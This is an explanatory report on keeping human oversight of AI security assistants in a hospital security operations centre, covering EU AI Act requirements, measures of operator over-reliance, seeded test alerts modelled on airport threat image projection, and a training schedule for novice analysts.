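### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. It also generally forbids acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until two competent people have verified it separately.

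Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would be unlikely to comply if an untrained generalist were the only overseer of a high-risk security agent, but it might comply if it involved a trained second person.

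But most security assistants probably fall outside these rules. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which here means road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55 of the Act, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same view. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that they list cybersecurity monitoring of energy-grid networks as not high-risk. But they list a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures. One product could do both, since a strange shutdown command may come from a fault or an intruder.

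The exclusion is in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create an exemption, and it covers only systems used solely for cybersecurity. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. This possibility is more relevant to hospitals, because they are not on the list of critical infrastructure.

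The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or automation. But it treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that explains alerts to a water company seems to remain outside the high-risk rules. An agent that can disconnect the company's pumps is harder to classify, because its purpose is cybersecurity but its failure could endanger people. The Commission's draft guidelines date from May, before the amendment. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

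The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. The rules cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

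Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk class of the security assistant, and must take account of staff knowledge and experience. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### When attacks move faster than approval

Critics of human approval can point out that it is too slow to stop some attacks. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average time that criminal intruders took to move from the first machine to another at 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 51 seconds. Even an alert operator will be too late to stop an attack that spreads in under a minute, and requiring approval from a second person who has to wake up and log in will add to the delay.

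The objection is right about some attacks, but it supports only fast containment, not closing alerts automatically. Closing an alert in one minute instead of thirty doesn't make anything safer. The automatic policy in Canale's simulation both contained threats and closed alerts, and the closing is probably why so many attacks got through.

People can still control fast containment by approving it in advance. The hospital's security staff could decide during the day that the system may isolate any office laptop that starts encrypting files in bulk. They could test the rule on old alerts, limit how many laptops the system may isolate in an hour, and list the machines it must never touch. At night the system would act within seconds, without needing the generalist's approval or a language model's verdict.

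Advance approval works less well for the ward workstation, because waiting and isolating it can both harm patients. The hospital can reduce the harm from isolation by giving nurses an up-to-date printed medication chart and a second computer on a separate network, so they can still check a dose. It could then let the operator approve the isolation without asking anyone else, and perhaps let the system isolate the workstation automatically for the clearest attacks.

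## Training, seeded tests and measures of reliance

Restricting who may approve which actions works better if the hospital knows how often its operators accept bad advice. The hospital has to measure this rate because operators' confidence is a poor guide to it.

### Why agreement proves little

The rate at which operators agree with the assistant is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives advice on 1,000 alerts and gets 950 right. One operator accepts all 950 correct answers and rejects all 50 wrong ones. Another never reads the evidence and rejects 1 answer in 20 at random, which means accepting about 47 or 48 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the assistant about 95% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same objection to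 counting how often people adopt advice.

The hospital therefore needs separate figures for wrong and right advice:

share of wrong advice accepted = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice given

share of right advice rejected = right advice rejected / all right advice given.

It should also split each figure by verdict, because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. Bono's phishing trial provides all four figures and the error rates of analysts who judged the same kinds of email without the agent.

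| Mistake | Result | With verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict | Missed attack | 46% | 17% |
| Accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict | False alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Rejecting a right "harmless" verdict | False alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Rejecting a right "malicious" verdict | Missed attack | 12% | 18% |

Going by the column with verdicts alone, people seem slightly more gullible about "malicious" verdicts. But almost half of the analysts without the agent also thought those harmless emails were malicious, so the verdict changed few minds. The hospital needs a third measure to see this:

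unaided accuracy = correct decisions with the assistant off / all decisions with the assistant off,

counted separately for attacks and harmless events.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines the two columns by asking what share of the people who would have disagreed with the advice went along with it:

influence = (share disagreeing without advice − share disagreeing with advice) / share disagreeing without advice.

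In the phishing trial, this is (83 − 54) / 83, or about 35%, for wrong "harmless" verdicts and (52 − 46) / 52, or about 12%, for wrong "malicious" verdicts.

If operators record a judgement before they see the verdict, the hospital can see directly when they change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. The rate depends on which cases are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the AI misled people in only 1.7% of the cases they had first answered correctly, but those cases appear to include many in which the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

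Some researchers skip these measures and compare only the accuracy of people with and without AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). That comparison can help a hospital decide whether to keep an assistant, but it does not show what to correct. Suppose two operators each accept half of an assistant's wrong "harmless" verdicts. Without it, one misses 15% of similar attacks and the other misses 50%. The first operator trusts the assistant too much and might do better if the interface hid the verdict at first. The second needs to be taught to recognise the attacks.

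### Threat images in airport scans

These measures require cases with known answers, but a SOC seldom learns which of its closed alerts were attacks. One solution is to mix test cases, called seeded cases, into ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that threat images typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without the image. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

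Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Scores based on about 100 images per officer had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a result has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per officer in half a year.

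More images were needed as officers' scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because scores hardly separate good officers from weaker ones when nearly everyone is close to the maximum. Scores may have risen because officers became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images.

To check whether the scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But officers found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats. Some projected images also look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger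 warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. A seeded alert would have the same weakness if, for instance, its account name appeared nowhere else in the hospital's records.

### Do people miss more when targets are rare?

Projected images may also keep officers alert to threats they would otherwise almost never see. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching pictures somewhat like baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

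*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool in pictures of everyday objects. Ten could not change their answers. They missed 10% of tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. After their corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit.

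Later experiments limit that conclusion. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The "harmless" verdicts in Bono's trial had a similar effect on analysts. Caruso and colleagues also found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average across studies.

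The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Giving SOC operators such feedback on every alert could strengthen the habit of answering "harmless".

Feedback on cases that do contain a target seems to work better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and added trials that always contained one of the two. In one experiment, the added trials raised the share of targets found in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. Students who received feedback on the added trials did better overall.

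But detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials, rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. Similarly, a hospital that seeded only phishing emails might do little to help its operators recognise a stolen supplier password. Results from a baggage-screening game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, also suggest that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

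Seeded cases can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe added so many test images to a simulated screening task that targets appeared in 44% of pictures instead of 4%. Searchers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms than pairs of searchers without the test images. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in searchers' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes and advised against a clinical trial.

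Evidence from airports is more favourable but less detailed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection was better at airports that had adopted projected images than at others, though the airports may have differed in other ways. The evidence therefore supports using seeded cases to measure performance more than using them to improve it. All of this research concerns visual search, and nobody appears to have tested seeded cases in a SOC's daily work.

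### How many cases a small team needs

A seeded attack measures overtrust only if the assistant's advice about it is wrong. The hospital therefore has to plant a false "harmless" verdict next to the attack, as Bono did. The number of such cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²,

where p is the share of wrong verdicts that operators accept, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If operators accept about half of the wrong verdicts and the hospital wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. A margin of 5 points would take about 384.

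Suppose the hospital's five generalists take turns on night duty and the one on duty checks 20 alerts a night, or 600 a month. If 3% of them are seeded and half of those are attacks with a false "harmless" verdict, the hospital collects nine useful results a month. It would need almost 11 months to collect 96 results for the whole team and more than four years for one generalist.

Even then, it could detect only large changes. If it ran 96 cases before a training course and 96 after, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be due to chance. The operators should also receive a wide variety of cases, because if all five saw the same 20 attacks, the result would depend heavily on how difficult those 20 were.

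The hospital can get results sooner with practice sessions. If each generalist judged 20 attacks with false verdicts every three months, mixed with other alerts, the team would produce 100 results per quarter. Operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would at 2.40 a.m., so the sessions would measure their ability, while the few seeded cases on night duty would give some idea of how they normally work. Several hospitals could also share cases and pool their results.

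### When a test does real harm

An operator who believes a seeded attack is real may isolate a real machine. To prevent this, the program that carries out containment can be separate from the assistant and keep the list of seeded cases. If the operator orders containment for one of them, the program blocks the action and reveals the test. The assistant must not have access to the list, or it could reveal the test to the operator too early.

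A generalist who responded correctly to a seeded supplier login would phone the supplier, who might then suspend an account that the ward needs. Software cannot block that call, so the interface should reveal the test as soon as the operator asks for the supplier's number or tries to wake the on-call analyst. Tests on ordinary shifts should also leave out machines that patients depend on and stop during a real incident or a flood of alerts.

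The seeded records also need a separate store. If they stayed in the hospital's real logs, the assistant could find the invented login weeks later and treat it as evidence of an intruder.

A more serious danger is that an operator mistakes a real attack for a test. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where officers may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected image. The hospital should tell operators to treat every alert as real until the program identifies it as a test, and should keep tests rare enough that this assumption is nearly always right.

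Staff may also resent secret tests, especially if the assistant deliberately misleads them. The airport officers in Buser and colleagues' study knew they were being monitored, and a hospital can also tell its staff in advance that tests occur, what they involve and who sees the results. Becker and colleagues report that baggage screeners have said projected images made their work more engaging, but those tests did not involve false advice. Managers should not punish anyone for results on a handful of cases, since even 100 cases per person would not be reliable enough.

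### Meeting the assistant's failures in training

Telling people that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

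The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, then missed one. Later it missed another, and finally it gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Error | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

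The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault. The groups were similar at the second, probably because the warned group had by then experienced a failure too. The training did not reduce commission errors. Students who had experienced missed faults looked at the system's readings more often when no alarm was on, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Each group had about a dozen people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast between the two kinds of error is clear.

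People apparently need to experience an aid's wrong diagnoses to make fewer commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

The early failure also reduced students' trust in the aid, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly even after that, but the session lasted at most two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through months of night duty. The experiment also did not measure whether these students rejected more correct advice. A hospital that plants errors in training should measure this, since operators who stop believing correct "malicious" verdicts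 will miss attacks.

Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. In training, a supervisor could therefore ask novices to state what a log row shows and whether it fits the verdict.

Reichenbach and colleagues required every student to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand before using the aid. This may be one reason far fewer students followed wrong advice than in the 2008 experiment. But the two studies also differed in other ways, and neither compared people who had passed such a test with people who had not.

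### A practice schedule for a novice

The schedule below applies these findings to a new generalist at the hospital. The stage lengths are guesses that the hospital should adjust based on its own results.

| When | What the novice does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | Investigates old alerts without the assistant, and an experienced analyst explains each answer | Tested elsewhere: programmers and school students learned more without ready answers |
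| Weeks 5–6 | Uses the assistant on old alerts with planted errors, including wrong verdicts of both kinds and attacks it never reports | Tested elsewhere: process-control simulations |
| Weeks 5–6 | Looks for invented details and missing lines in the assistant's summaries | Untested |
| Every shift from week 7 | Investigates two low-risk alerts with the assistant off | Untested |
| Every month | Receives a few seeded cases during ordinary work | Tested elsewhere: airports. Tested in security only in a one-off trial of planted verdicts |
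| Every three months | Works through an outage drill | Untested as a drill, though short refreshers have been tested elsewhere |
| After passing a test | Receives wider permissions | Untested |

In the outage drill, the hospital switches the assistant off for an hour during the day, with an experienced analyst present. The novice has to write searches by hand, find the right phone numbers and hand a case over to another person. Frank and Kluge's refresher experiments suggest that doing these steps would work better than reading about them.

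At first, the novice may only pass alerts on, and a second person makes every decision to close an alert or contain an attack. After passing a test, the novice may make the decisions that the hospital's scheme leaves to the operator, but still needs a second person's approval where the scheme requires it, regardless of the test score.

The test could contain 20 attacks that the assistant has wrongly called harmless, with a pass mark of 17. If the cases are independent, a novice who normally catches 90% of these attacks has an 87% chance of passing, and one who catches 75% has a 23% chance. Someone who catches only 54%, like the professionals in Bono's trial, has less than a 1% chance. A short test can therefore keep out people who accept most of what the assistant tells them, but it will fail some good operators and pass some mediocre ones.

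The 20 attacks need to be mixed with a larger number of harmless alerts for which the assistant gives correct verdicts. Otherwise a novice could pass by calling everything an attack, or could notice that the assistant was always wrong. The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. It can use the results to choose further training, which should include more unreported attacks for novices who overlook those and more wrong verdicts for novices who accept them.

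The wider permissions should lapse after six months unless the novice passes the test again with new cases. The novice should also take a new test when the hospital changes the assistant's model, because the new model may make different mistakes and explain them more convincingly.
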